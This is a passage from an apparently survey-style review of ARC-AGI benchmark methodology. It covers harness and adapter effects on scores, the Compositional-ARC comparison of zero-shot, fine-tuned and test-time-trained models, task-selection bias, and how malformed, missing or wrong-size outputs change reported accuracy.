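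That conclusion was reasonable in March but now looks too strong. Tufa Labs' 72.56% comes from private games that no contestant had seen, and Frieder scored 75.56% on the semi-private ones. Frieder's agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to read. The model's weights do not change during play. These methods evidently carry over to unfamiliar games, but measuring how much they add would require running the same model without them.

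In *CAN LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested whether models can do this engineering themselves. The model built a harness starting from a nearly empty folder, played five public games with it, and revised it twice based on the results. They used twenty other public games to measure whether the revisions helped. They ran the experiment three times for each of nine combinations of model and effort setting.

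The resulting harnesses scored anywhere from zero to near the maximum. Revising them raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five practice games but by only 2.8 on the other twenty (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). One harness's score on the twenty games rose from 29 to 54, while another's fell from 44 to 22 as the new version made fewer calls to the model. The models never left a harness unchanged. Keeping whichever version had done best on the practice games would have raised the gain on the other twenty to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after they had the results.

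### Which number describes the model?

ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a fair comparison. Every company's model gets the same interface and all the information it needs, and must choose what to write down. ARC Prize considers it a real weakness if a model fails to record something it will need later, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. It also wants to keep human ingenuity out of the score, since a harness full of good advice about games would make the score reflect the skill of the harness's author.

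OpenAI replies that a benchmark never tests a model in isolation. Its models are trained to reason privately with access to their earlier reasoning, and customers use them that way. Removing that reasoning after each move is also a design choice, and an unusual one. The human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, is closer to the human test in this respect. It also contains no advice about the games, unlike a harness built specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

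Constantin (2026) takes the strongest position in the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the evidence doesn't support it. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's test and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 98.6% on the hidden games at the same effort setting. Most of that difference must come from the model. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness.

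Lehmann and Vahdati swapped harnesses between models and showed that neither the model nor the harness is enough alone. Two weaker models, Terra and Luna, did not score higher when they played through harnesses that Sol had built, so they were limited by their own play. Sol still scored near zero when it played through harnesses that Claude Sonnet had built, which shows that the harness can also be the limit.

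ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard harness and provider adapters, and the ranking of the leading models depends on which are used. Faisal reports that in the standard harness Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The adapter scores are the better guide to what a customer can get from each company's service, and to what the model can do when it keeps its own train of thought. But outsiders can't inspect the private reasoning that an adapter preserves, and each company builds its own adapter, so a small difference between two adapter scores may come from the software. The standard scores avoid that problem but put models that do most of their thinking in private at a disadvantage.

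## Zero-shot, fine-tuned and test-time-trained models on the same tasks

The scores in the last four sections mostly come from different tasks under different rules, so they can't show how much each kind of preparation contributes. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares zero-shot, fine-tuned and test-time-trained models on the same 8,546 new puzzles. The puzzles test whether a model that has seen the parts of a rule can combine them, an ability called systematic generalisation.

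### Three signals and their combination

Every grid is 10 by 10 and holds one or two objects, each a group of touching cells of one colour. A puzzle's full rule changes an object in three ways, one signalled by the object's shape, one by its colour, and one by the presence of a particular second object (the neighbour). An object can move one cell right or down, rotate a quarter-turn, be reflected, grow one cell left or up, or turn red or orange. The pairing of signals with changes differs between puzzles, so a model cannot memorise, for example, that yellow objects move down.

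Here is a smaller version of such a puzzle:

```
Shape: an L moves down one cell
0 2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 2 2 0 0  ->  0 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 2 2 0 0

Colour: an object of colour 4 flips upside down
0 4 0 0 0      4 4 4 0 0
0 4 0 0 0  ->  0 4 0 0 0
4 4 4 0 0      0 4 0 0 0

Neighbour: in a grid with a 9, the other object grows to the left
0 0 6 0 0      0 6 6 0 0
0 0 6 0 0  ->  0 6 6 0 0
0 0 0 0 9      0 0 0 0 9

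All three: an L of colour 4 in a grid with a 9
0 4 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 4 4 0 0  ->  4 4 4 0 0
0 0 0 0 9      4 4 0 0 9
```

In the full-rule setting, the model gets three demonstrations like the last one and must apply the same combination to a new input. In the parts-only setting, it gets twelve demonstrations, two for each single signal and two for each pair of signals, and the test input is the first grid to contain all three signals.

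The zero-shot models were GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The fine-tuned models were two from the ARChitects, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger had trained on RE-ARC, ConceptARC and one of BARC's synthetic collections. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network of 5.7 million parameters from scratch, using a method that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni devised in 2023 for an invented language. The rule changes with every training puzzle, so the network must infer it from the demonstrations. Its training puzzles came from the same generator as the test puzzles but never used the test set's combination of changes.

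The table gives the percentage of exact matches, and the percentage of answers with the right shapes wherever they were placed:

| Model | Full rule: exact | Full rule: shapes | Parts only: exact | Parts only: shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28 | 57.02 | 0.99 | 9.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08 | 52.34 | 2.66 | 12.81 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04 | 68.74 | 0.53 | 5.65 |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 85.85 | 86.05 | 0.87 | 2.54 |
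| Fine-tuned 3B, test-time training | — | — | 73.70 | 86.88 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 95.71 | 96.78 | 0.70 | 9.75 |
| Fine-tuned 8B, test-time training | — | — | 78.20 | 88.26 |
| 5.7M network trained for composition | 99.92 | 99.92 | 78.26 | 80.49 |

When the models saw the full rule, those trained on grid puzzles did far better than the general ones. When they saw only its parts, every language model scored below 3% unless it had trained on the test puzzles' demonstrations. The fine-tuned 8B model, nearly perfect in the first setting, did slightly worse than GPT-4o in the second, so fine-tuning alone did not help there. Test-time training then raised its score by more than 77 points. The comparison of the 8B model with and without test-time training is the cleanest in the study, because both runs used the same starting weights, tokeniser and search procedure.

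(The dashes mark runs that Mondorf and colleagues left out on purpose. The full-rule demonstrations show the held-out combination itself, so training on them would have defeated the test.)

### What the wrong answers looked like

Every model had the right number of objects of each colour in at least 97.8% of its answers. This figure is almost uninformative because no rule in the main test set recolours anything, so a model that copied the input would score 100%. Shape accuracy is more informative. GPT-4o drew the right shapes in 57% of the full-rule puzzles but got the whole grid right in 22%, so in about a third of the puzzles it found the right object but put it in the wrong place.

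The prompt asked for the word "output:" followed by a 10 by 10 list, and more than 99% of replies followed this format in nearly every condition. The exceptions were in the parts-only setting, where adding a picture of the puzzle to the prompt lowered the rate of valid replies to 94.09% for Gemini and 77.24% for GPT-4o, perhaps because the prompt had become so long. The published accuracies exclude invalid replies, which hardly changes scores near 1%. Pictures also lowered accuracy in both settings, with Gemini's falling from 30.08% to 17.19% when it was given the full rule.

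Mondorf and colleagues sorted the parts-only errors by what the model had done instead of applying all three changes. These are percentages of each model's errors:

| Model | Copied the input | Applied one change | Applied two | Right shape, wrong place | Wrong shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 11.4 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 58.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5.1 | 30.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
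| Fine-tuned 3B | 55.3 | 25.1 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 0.5 | 53.4 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuned 8B, test-time training | 2.5 | 5.1 | 71.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| 5.7M network | 3.3 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

The rest were unreadable outputs and grids with, for example, the wrong number of objects.

The 8B model could evidently apply some of the changes before test-time training, since more than half its wrong answers applied one change correctly. After the training, its errors typically left out one of the three changes, usually the one signalled by colour or by shape and seldom the one signalled by the neighbour. The 5.7M network had almost the same exact-match score but failed quite differently, mostly drawing shapes that did not match the result of applying either one or two of the changes.

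### What the comparison controls for

All the models faced the same 8,546 puzzles and the same scoring, but they differed in nearly everything else. The researchers newly generated the puzzles, so no model could have found the answers on the web. With this many puzzles, chance moves a score of 78% by only about half a point.

The 5.7M network trained on 82,908 puzzles from the same generator for roughly 100 hours on one data-centre processor. It reads a grid as 25 blocks of 2 by 2 cells, a format made for this test. Mondorf and colleagues chose its settings from 25 trial runs, using validation puzzles with the same held-out combination as the test puzzles. GPT-4o had none of these advantages, so the scores of 78.26% for the network and 0.99% for GPT-4o compare a specialised model with a general one.

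The specialist network also learned something narrower than its headline result suggests. Averaged over four data splits, it scored 86.73% on parts-only puzzles. It still scored 75.27% without the single-signal demonstrations, but its score fell to 21.01% without the paired ones. So it could usually go from two changes to three, but rarely build the full rule from single changes.

Test-time training may have helped in two ways. Mondorf and colleagues' description suggests that they trained one adapter on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together, which is more than 100,000 pairs, each repeated 48 times in altered form. If so, the 8B model learned the signals in each puzzle and also got extensive practice at this type of puzzle, including the step from one change to two. Adapting to each puzzle separately would have shown how much of the gain came from the practice.

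The software around the models differed too. The ARChitects' models ran with their usual search and ranking, whereas each general model got one query per puzzle to limit cost, and o3-mini ran at low effort. The prompt told the models to return only the grid, with no explanation, and Gemini's version also forbade code. GPT-4o and Gemini therefore had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the condition in which language models have done worst on ARC.

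Every puzzle in the main test set combines a move, a reflection and growth. These three give the same result in any order, so a model does not need to work out the sequence, as it would for a quarter-turn combined with growth. The 5.7M network averaged about 90% on the other three data splits, which hold out different combinations. Mondorf and colleagues tested the language models only on the main split, so the tie between the small network and the 8B model might not hold on the others.

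Finally, the general models tested here are old. Vahdati and colleagues record 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, where tasks often combine rules, and later models score higher. The 0.53% for o3-mini describes only one cheap setting in early 2025, and current models may well solve most of these puzzles from the parts alone.

### The same stages on real ARC tasks

Compositional-ARC leaves out most of what makes ARC varied. Yang and colleagues, whose main aim was to test training on near misses, also took three open models through the stages of preparation on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each row adds one step to the row above, and the figures are percentages solved:

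| Stage | Llama, 3B | Minitron, 8B | Qwen3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ARC training | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned | 12.37 | 17.12 | 23.50 |
| + test-time training | 34.62 | 41.12 | 31.25 |
| + transformed copies of the task | 47.88 | 60.50 | 61.25 |
| + ranking across the copies | 52.12 | 63.38 | 63.75 |
| + depth-first search | 59.38 | 71.25 | 96.25 |

Test-time training gave Llama and Minitron their largest single gains, 22 and 24 points respectively. The Compositional-ARC results also show its importance, but here fine-tuning alone raised scores too, probably because some evaluation tasks resemble the practice tasks.

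Qwen3's gain from search, the last step, looks wrong. It was 32.5 points, compared with about 7 or 8 for the other two models. Overlap between these tasks and Qwen3's training data may be part of the reason, or the last run may have changed other settings as well.

### What a score has to come with

These two studies show which facts a reader needs before setting one kind of model against another.

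Reports of a model's score should describe the puzzles it was trained on and how similar they were to the test puzzles. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3 solved 96.46% of ConceptARC but only 42.84% of 1D-ARC, whose single-row grids ought to be easier for a language model. The most likely reason is that its training puzzles were more like ConceptARC than 1D-ARC. This information is usually missing for commercial models.

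Every solver may read the test demonstrations, but a report should say whether the model's weights changed in response, and whether the system adapted to one task at a time or to all of them together. Labels can hide this. In their main results, Yang and colleagues label Llama's 59.38% "SFT only", meaning supervised fine-tuning only, although the figure includes test-time training and everything else in the table above. Llama scored 12% with fine-tuning alone.

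**Attempts.** Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave GPT-4 one attempt at each of the 400 original training tasks, and it solved 59. With three attempts, using rotated and transposed versions of the tasks, it solved 85. On the 400 harder evaluation tasks, the same change raised the number solved from 15 to 32. Yang and colleagues allow two answers on the ARC-AGI sets and one on the other four collections they use, so the scores within their own paper follow different rules. Scores also depend on whether a system must choose one of its answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues report both the share of tasks where the single voted answer is right and the share where any of 1,000 sampled answers is right. Only the first resembles a contest score.

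Yang and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a figure they copied from ARC Prize's leaderboard. The same leaderboard also lists it at 37.6%, so the lower score presumably comes from a run with little or no reasoning. Yang and colleagues' best model scored 33.06%, which is between the two, but on the public tasks, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private ones.

**Task selection.** A percentage means little until the reader knows which tasks are in the denominator, and who or what chose them.

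### Keeping only the solvable tasks

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to choose its own test-time training settings, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and no ARC training. For each task, the model wrote a short configuration: which transformed copies to train on, the learning rate, the number of passes, and whether to train on all the text or only the output grids. They sampled 15 configurations for each of 11 training tasks, kept those that led to a correct answer, and trained the model to write more like them. They tested it on 8 other tasks with five configurations each.

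Of these 40 configurations, 72.5% led to the right grid, compared with 20% before the model had learned to choose configurations. The model solved none of the tasks without adaptation, and its success rate was 100% with the best settings people had found.

Zweiger and colleagues call that last result an upper bound, but it follows from how they picked the tasks. They kept only tasks that the model could solve after test-time training with the best settings. They disclose this, and the choice is sensible for their question, since a task that no configuration can solve gives no evidence about choosing configurations. But it means that the 72.5% cannot be compared with any other ARC score. A system that solved only these eight tasks would score 2% on the full public evaluation set.

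*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering as common practice and also uses 11 training and 8 test tasks. Its method alternates between consolidating what a model has recently learned and training it on data it generates itself. It scored 80% against 72.5% for the earlier system, or 32 configurations out of 40 instead of 29, all from the same few tasks. The study's baseline of test-time training without learned choices scored 10%, while Zweiger and colleagues reported 20% for what appears to be the same baseline. That is a difference of four configurations, so a gain of three is hard to trust.

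Selecting tasks distorts scores less when the system used to select them is a different kind from the one being tested. Xu, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 50 tasks, all of which a search program could solve, but that did not guarantee any language model a particular score. Selection can also lower scores. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out evaluation tasks that the programs of 2020 had solved, which is part of why those programs would do badly on it. Their drop in score from the old corpus to the new one therefore overstates how much harder the tasks are in general.

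## Malformed and missing outputs, and what they say about ability

A score depends on which tasks testers choose and which answers they count. Some attempts produce no grid that software can compare with the correct one, for example because the model writes only an explanation, runs out of tokens while reasoning, or writes a program that crashes. Such failures can hide considerable ability or almost none, and a single percentage doesn't show which.

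### How an attempt fails before anyone checks its cells

The correct answer to the mirror puzzle is `[[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,0,0]]`. Each of these replies would score zero:

```
No grid          Flip every row from left to right.
Illegal value    [[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,0,black]]
Ragged rows      [[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,0]]
Cut off          [[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,
Wrong size       [[0,0,7],[0,8,7]]
```

The wrong-size reply is a valid output because a parser can read it as a legal two-row grid. The other four are failed generations, so the software has nothing to compare. But the reply with no grid contains the right rule, and the ragged one is missing only one black cell. A person marking these by hand would probably conclude that the model had understood the puzzle in most of them.

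A system that writes programs can also fail because a program crashes or loops until the software stops it. The Python version of the mistaken column rule, for example, writes to the third cell of every row, so it would crash on a test input two cells wide. Many programs avoid crashing by returning the input unchanged in cases they don't cover. Pourcel and colleagues reproduce one that checks the grid's height and width, returns a stored pattern for each of four sizes, and returns the input for any other size. It will almost never crash, but it contains no rule, so a low crash rate is weak evidence that programs are right.

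An answer can also stop at the token limit, either partway through the grid or, more often with reasoning models, before the grid begins. The model may also refuse to answer, for example by replying that the demonstrations don't determine a rule. That reply could be correct if the puzzle is ambiguous, but it scores zero.

### What studies mean by "invalid"

Studies draw the line in different places. In *Compositional-ARC* a wrong-size grid counts as invalid. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, report instead how often a model's grid differs in shape from the correct one. The treatment of failures differs as well:

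| Study | Test of an answer | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Compositional-ARC* | "output:" and a 10 by 10 list | left out of the accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | shape, then cells | counted as wrong |
| Pourcel and colleagues | whether the program runs, then its grids | programs that raise an error are not revised |
| Nishat and colleagues | a grid between tags, or code that runs | no separate count |

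Wu and colleagues do not say how they classify replies that contain no readable grid. They probably count them as shape mismatches, because in one experiment Mistral's mismatch rate was above 80% even on puzzles that only change an object's colour. A model that was only miscounting rows would be unlikely to get the shape wrong that often.

In *Compositional-ARC*, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave valid replies to 94.09% of the parts-only puzzles when the prompt included a picture, and about 505 replies were invalid. But the study attributes 7.60% of Gemini's errors, or about 640 replies, to format. The difference may come from lists that the parser accepted but a later check found were not legal 10 by 10 grids. Neither number is wrong, but they give different rates of invalid replies.

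### Splitting a score in two

A score over all attempts is the product of two rates:

> accuracy = valid-output rate × conditional accuracy

Conditional accuracy is the share of valid outputs that are correct. The formula applies when malformed and missing outputs are counted as wrong. If the tester excludes them, the published figure is already the conditional accuracy.

GPT-4o had the most severe formatting problem in *Compositional-ARC*. With a picture in the prompt, it gave valid replies to only 77.24% of the parts-only puzzles, and its published accuracy, which leaves out the rest, was 0.86%. The accuracy over all 8,546 puzzles is therefore

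> 77.24% × 0.86% ≈ 0.66%

(If 0.86% were the accuracy over all puzzles, the conditional accuracy would be 1.11%. But then format errors would make up 22.96% of all errors, and the study gives 22.91%, which is what 0.66% implies.)

GPT-4o failed on more than 99% of the puzzles, and formatting problems account for less than a quarter of those failures. Among the replies the software could read, it was wrong just as often.

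The missing replies could in principle hide much more. If every one of them had contained the right grid, GPT-4o would have scored 0.66% + 22.76% ≈ 23.4%. In general, the invalid replies leave a range:

> lowest = valid-output rate × conditional accuracy
> highest = lowest + (1 − valid-output rate)

If 23% of replies are unreadable, we know the score only to within 23 points unless there is other evidence about what those replies contained. GPT-4o's attempts at the same puzzles without the picture provide such evidence. In that test, 99.40% of its replies were valid, and 0.99% of the valid ones were right. With the picture, it would have needed the right answer in 19% of its unreadable replies to score even 5%, about 22 times its rate on the readable ones.

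The conclusion would be different for a model that is accurate when it answers. Suppose a model returns a grid for 80 of 100 tasks and gets 60 right. Its conditional accuracy is 75% and its score is 60%, which could have been as high as 80% if all the missing answers had been right. The missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample, because a model tends to run out of tokens on hard tasks, where it would have done worse than 75%. Conditional accuracy therefore usually overstates the ability of a model that fails on difficult puzzles. It would understate that of a model that failed for an irrelevant reason, such as a parser that rejects large grids in an unfamiliar format.

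Two conditional accuracies may also be measured on different puzzles. GPT-4o scored 0.86% on the roughly 6,600 puzzles it answered with pictures, and 0.99% on the roughly 8,500 it answered without them. A fairer comparison would use only the puzzles that both versions answered.

### The right size and the wrong grid

Wu and colleagues separate errors of size from errors of content. They gave models of 2023 and 2024 a set of 100 ARC training tasks as number grids, and told them to return only the answer, without analysis. The first two columns of figures are theirs, and the last divides the correct answers by the grids of the right size:

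| Model | Correct | Wrong size | Correct, if right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 48% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 3% | 34% | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3% | 27% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5% | 33% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 9% | 29% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 9% | 24% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 35% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% | 21.3% |

They also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 50 of the tasks. It scored 18%, one task more than GPT-4o's 16% on the same 50. Both models produced grids of the wrong size 10% of the time.

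GPT-4o would have scored at most 30% if all 11 of its wrong-size grids had been correct instead. Its other 70 wrong answers had the right size but the wrong contents. The same calculation gives the weaker models a higher maximum, but the table gives little reason to think they would have come near it. Mixtral got 21 more sizes right than Mistral but solved only one more task.

The models were fine-tuned on 400 other ARC tasks. Llama-3's score rose from 5% to 9%, mostly because more of its right-sized grids had the correct contents. If the share of right-sized grids that were correct had stayed at 7.5%, the increase in right-sized grids to 71% would have raised the score only to 71% × 7.5% ≈ 5.3%. Mistral produced 14 more grids of the right size but only one more correct answer. With 100 tasks, none of these gains in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance.

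To find out which parts of a rule the models could handle, Wu and colleagues went through the ARC tasks and chose six simple operations that, between them, make up most of the rules. Their benchmark, ARAOC (Abstraction and Reasoning on Atom Operation Corpus), has 100 puzzles for each operation, each with three demonstrations and one test input. Four of the operations leave the grid's size alone: moving an object, changing its colour, copying it to another place, and filling its hollow interior. The other two enlarge the grid. Here is one example of each, on a very small input:

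```
Mirror (to the right)          Scale

3 0  ->  3 0 0 3               5 0  ->  5 0 0 0
3 3      3 3 3 3               5 5      5 5 0 0

5 0 5 0

5 5 5 5
```

"Mirror" attaches a reflected copy to the original grid, doubling its height or width. "Scale" replaces every coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and every black cell with a black block of the same size, so a 3 by 3 input becomes 9 by 9.

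Each entry in the next table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of wrong-size grids. Llama-3 is the 8-billion-parameter version. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on all six operations, with 500 new puzzles for each. They also fine-tuned six more copies, each on 600 puzzles for every operation except the one it was tested on.

| Operation | GPT-4o | Llama-3 | Llama-3, trained on the other five | Llama-3, trained on all six |
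|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 13 / 0 | 1 / 19 | 10 / 17 | 13 / 9 |
| Copy | 15 / 0 | 4 / 13 | 6 / 22 | 14 / 8 |
| Change colour | 98 / 0 | 39 / 17 | 94 / 4 | 98 / 1 |
| Fill interior | 96 / 0 | 63 / 6 | 58 / 0 | 97 / 1 |
| Mirror | 12 / 48 | 2 / 96 | 5 / 81 | 27 / 54 |
| Scale | 2 / 72 | 1 / 89 | 2 / 96 | 78 / 4 |

On "move", GPT-4o's grids always had the right size, but only 13% of them were correct. (Another table in the paper puts its wrong-size rate at 3%.) The right sizes are not evidence that GPT-4o understood the rule, because copying the input would also give the right size every time. Most outputs in ARC-AGI-2 also have the same shape as their input, so copying would get most sizes right there too.

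GPT-4o's errors on "move" were mostly in the contents of the output grid. It solved 24% of puzzles when an object moved one step up, 17% when it moved three steps up, and 9% when it moved one step diagonally. It also did better on grids with sides half as long. When a puzzle combined "move" with "copy", GPT-4o solved 2% and gave a grid of the wrong size in 1%.

Wu and colleagues call the operations trivial for people, though they report no human scores on them. They conclude that language models lack fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge. The results support a narrower claim about models of that period answering immediately, because the prompt forbade the written reasoning that later raised ARC scores greatly.

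### When a wrong size is a reasoning error

A model may produce a wrong-size grid because it did not infer that the output should grow, or because it inferred the right size but lost count while writing. Several experiments on ARAOC help distinguish these causes.

One way to check whether a wrong-sized output reflects a failure to understand the rule is to keep the rule and shrink the grid. On grids averaging about ten cells a side, GPT-3.5 got the output size wrong on 27% of the "move" puzzles and 29% of the "copy" puzzles. On grids of about five cells a side, it got the size wrong on 1% of each. The rule had not changed, so nearly all the wrong sizes on the larger grids were slips in writing them out. Llama-3 improved much less, from 19% to 14% on "move", so its errors had some other cause as well.

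Another way is to train the model on the format without the rule. After training on 3,000 puzzles in the same layout from the other five operations, Llama-3 still got the output size wrong on 96% of the "scale" puzzles. When "scale" was among the trained operations, the rate was 4%. The wrong sizes on "scale" therefore came mainly from failing to work out what the output should be.

GPT-4o's 72% on "scale" probably has the same explanation. The inputs to "scale" are at most 5 by 5, and GPT-4o named the size of an input grid correctly every time Wu and colleagues asked, so counting the input can't have been the difficulty. But the outputs can be as large as 25 by 25, so some of the errors may still be mistakes in writing out the grid.

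The results on "mirror" are more mixed. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that described each grid in words, giving its width and height and then the coordinates of every coloured cell. GPT-4o then stated the right size in all 100 "mirror" puzzles, having been wrong in 48 before, and its accuracy rose from 12% to 30%. So it could work out that the grid doubles, at least when the demonstrations listed their sizes as numbers, and many of its earlier size errors must have arisen while it wrote out the rows. But the other 70 answers still had the wrong cells. On "scale", the same change gave 31 more grids of the right size but only two more correct answers. Correcting the size thus mostly revealed errors in the content.

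The order of writing also affects whether the contents are correct. When the reflected copy goes on the right, the model can copy each input row and then reverse it, but when it goes on the left, the model writes the reversed part first. GPT-4o solved 28% of small puzzles that reflect to the right and 13% of those that reflect to the left. Mixtral solved 7% and 0%, although it got the size wrong about equally often (74% and 73%).

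These results suggest two checks that need no new experiments. If a wrong-size grid is the same size as the input in a puzzle where the output should be larger, the model has probably applied the wrong rule. If the grid is one row short or one cell too wide, the model has probably miscounted. Wu and colleagues publish only a combined rate for both kinds of mismatch.

Sometimes a model fails only because of the format in which it must answer. When asked to reply with a picture of the output grid, GPT-4o solved none of the 100 ARC tasks, whether or not the prompt also gave the grids as numbers. When it got both the pictures and the numbers but answered in text, it solved 16. The zero therefore measures how well GPT-4o draws small coloured cells, not how well it grasps the rules.

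### Programs that crash and reasoning that runs out

Few studies publish failure rates for generated programs. Pourcel and colleagues generated 6,000 programs per task in 2025, and Nishat and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox in 2026, but neither study reports how many crashed or timed out. The closest figure comes from ARC-TGI, where 40% of the model-drafted generators ran on the first try. Solvers probably run on the first try more often, because a generator also has to produce valid random inputs.

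A crash loses the task if the system may write only one program, but if it may write thousands, crashes mostly just waste computing time. If half of a model's programs crash, fixing them all would double its chance of success per program, provided the repaired programs were as good as the others. In the earlier example of 3,000 tries with a 0.1% chance each, that would raise the chance of solving the task only from 95% to 99.8%.

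A working model can also appear to fail because of its output format. This may explain why the encoder-decoder model of Nishat and colleagues scored a suspicious 0.0% when it wrote grids directly. The same model scored 15.6% when the prompt also described the grids and the reasoning in words. The model may have omitted the tags that the software uses to extract the grid, or one training run may have gone wrong. The study does not report what share of replies were readable, which would have settled the question.

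For long-reasoning models, the main risk is running out of time or tokens. ARC Prize left the "high" runs of o3 and o4-mini off its leaderboard in 2025 because of missing answers. That year o3-mini, at its low setting, gave a valid reply to all 8,546 puzzles in both parts of *Compositional-ARC*. The models and puzzles differ, but the contrast is consistent with longer reasoning being more likely to hit a limit. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task. A cap of 100,000 would have stopped it before it answered, and the log would have looked the same as if the model had been repeating itself without progress.

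The 2026 scores limit how often the best models can have given missing, malformed or wrong-size answers, because such answers count as wrong. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so these answers account for at most 4.2% of its results. The limit is much looser for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scores 61.4%, so they could account for up to 38.6%.

Researchers also dispute outside ARC whether exhausting a token budget shows a lack of ability. Nishat and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models fail suddenly as puzzles become more complex, and note that the interpretation can depend on token budgets and output constraints. The direct test is to rerun the unfinished tasks with a larger limit. If the model then solves them, the first result reflected the limit rather than a lack of ability. However, there is some reason to count unfinished answers as failures on a benchmark that reports cost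 alongside accuracy.

### Counting, retrying, repairing and constraining

A tester who meets a failed generation can count it as wrong, leave it out, ask again, fix the answer, or prevent the failure in advance. The table shows the effect of the simplest choices on GPT-4o with pictures, and on the invented model that answers 80 tasks out of 100 and gets 60 right:

| Treatment of failures | GPT-4o with pictures | Invented model |
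|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.66% | 60% |
| Leave out | 0.86% | 75% |
| Retry once | 0.82% | 72% |
| Assume all were right | 23.4% | 80% |

**Retrying.** The retry figures assume that a second try fails as often as the first, independently of it. If the chance of a valid reply is *v*, the chance of getting one within *k* retries is

> 1 − (1 − v)^(k + 1)

The score is the share of outputs that are valid times the accuracy on those outputs, so retries can raise the score up to that accuracy but not above it. Retries help with random failures, such as a dropped connection or an occasional missing bracket. If the model runs out of tokens on the same hard puzzle every time, a retry doubles the cost without improving the score.

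Retrying is fair if the software can detect the failure without the correct answer, as it can when a grid's rows differ in length. But if the tester asks again because the grid has the wrong height, the retry reveals something about the solution. This would do no harm in *Compositional-ARC*, where the prompt says that every output is 10 by 10, but in ordinary ARC tasks the size is part of the answer. The solver may use a weaker check based on the demonstrations. If the output is twice as wide as the input in all three, it can reject its own grid when the width has not doubled.

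Some repairs, such as accepting lines of digits instead of JSON, change only the format of the answer. Others add missing parts of it. For example, software that fills short rows with black cells, because black is the most common colour, would turn the ragged reply to the mirror puzzle into the correct grid, whether or not the model had meant the last cell to be black. A tester who allows repairs of this second kind should report the score with and without them.

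A model can also repair its own programs, using what they did on the demonstrations. Pourcel and colleagues compared this with simply writing more programs, using the same budget of 6,000 per task. The figures are percentages of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, before any of the training on past attempts that the full system adds:

| Model | One program | 6,000 new programs | 3,000 new, 3,000 revised |
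|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.00 | 5.63 | 14.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.00 | 12.63 | 19.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.50 | 12.88 | 25.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.75 | 18.50 | 25.62 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.50 | 19.75 | 26.25 |

Revision raised every model's score by 6.5 to 12.4 points. This seems to conflict with Moghe and Chin's result that their system solved only three fewer tasks out of 400 without feedback on failed demonstrations. Their system already analysed each pattern in words before writing code and used a stronger model, so fewer of its failures may have been fixable by revision.

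Before the revision stage, Pourcel and colleagues removed every program that raised an error on an input grid, so the programs they repaired ran but produced incorrect grids. They did this because a crash gives the model less to learn from than an incorrect grid. This is a sensible use of a fixed budget, although it also discards any program that takes the right approach but crashes because of a small bug.

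A model can also produce a correct answer that is never submitted. Pourcel and colleagues pooled the programs of all five models and had at least one correct grid for 57.25% of the tasks, but their voting procedure submitted a correct grid for only 52%. The final score does not distinguish the remaining tasks, about 21 of 400, from those for which no program produced a correct grid.

Constrained decoding prevents malformed grids by blocking, at each step, every token that could not continue a legal grid. After `[[0,0,7],[0,8,7],[9,0`, for example, it would block the closing bracket until the row had a third cell, because the first row fixed the width at three. This makes illegal values and rows of unequal length impossible. It can't determine the correct width or number of rows, so the model can still produce a grid of the wrong size.

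The ARChitects' models have a small vocabulary that leaves little room for anything but grids, so they come close to testing how much eliminating malformed outputs would improve results. In *Compositional-ARC*, every reply from both models was valid, but without test-time training they did no better than GPT-4o on the parts-only puzzles.

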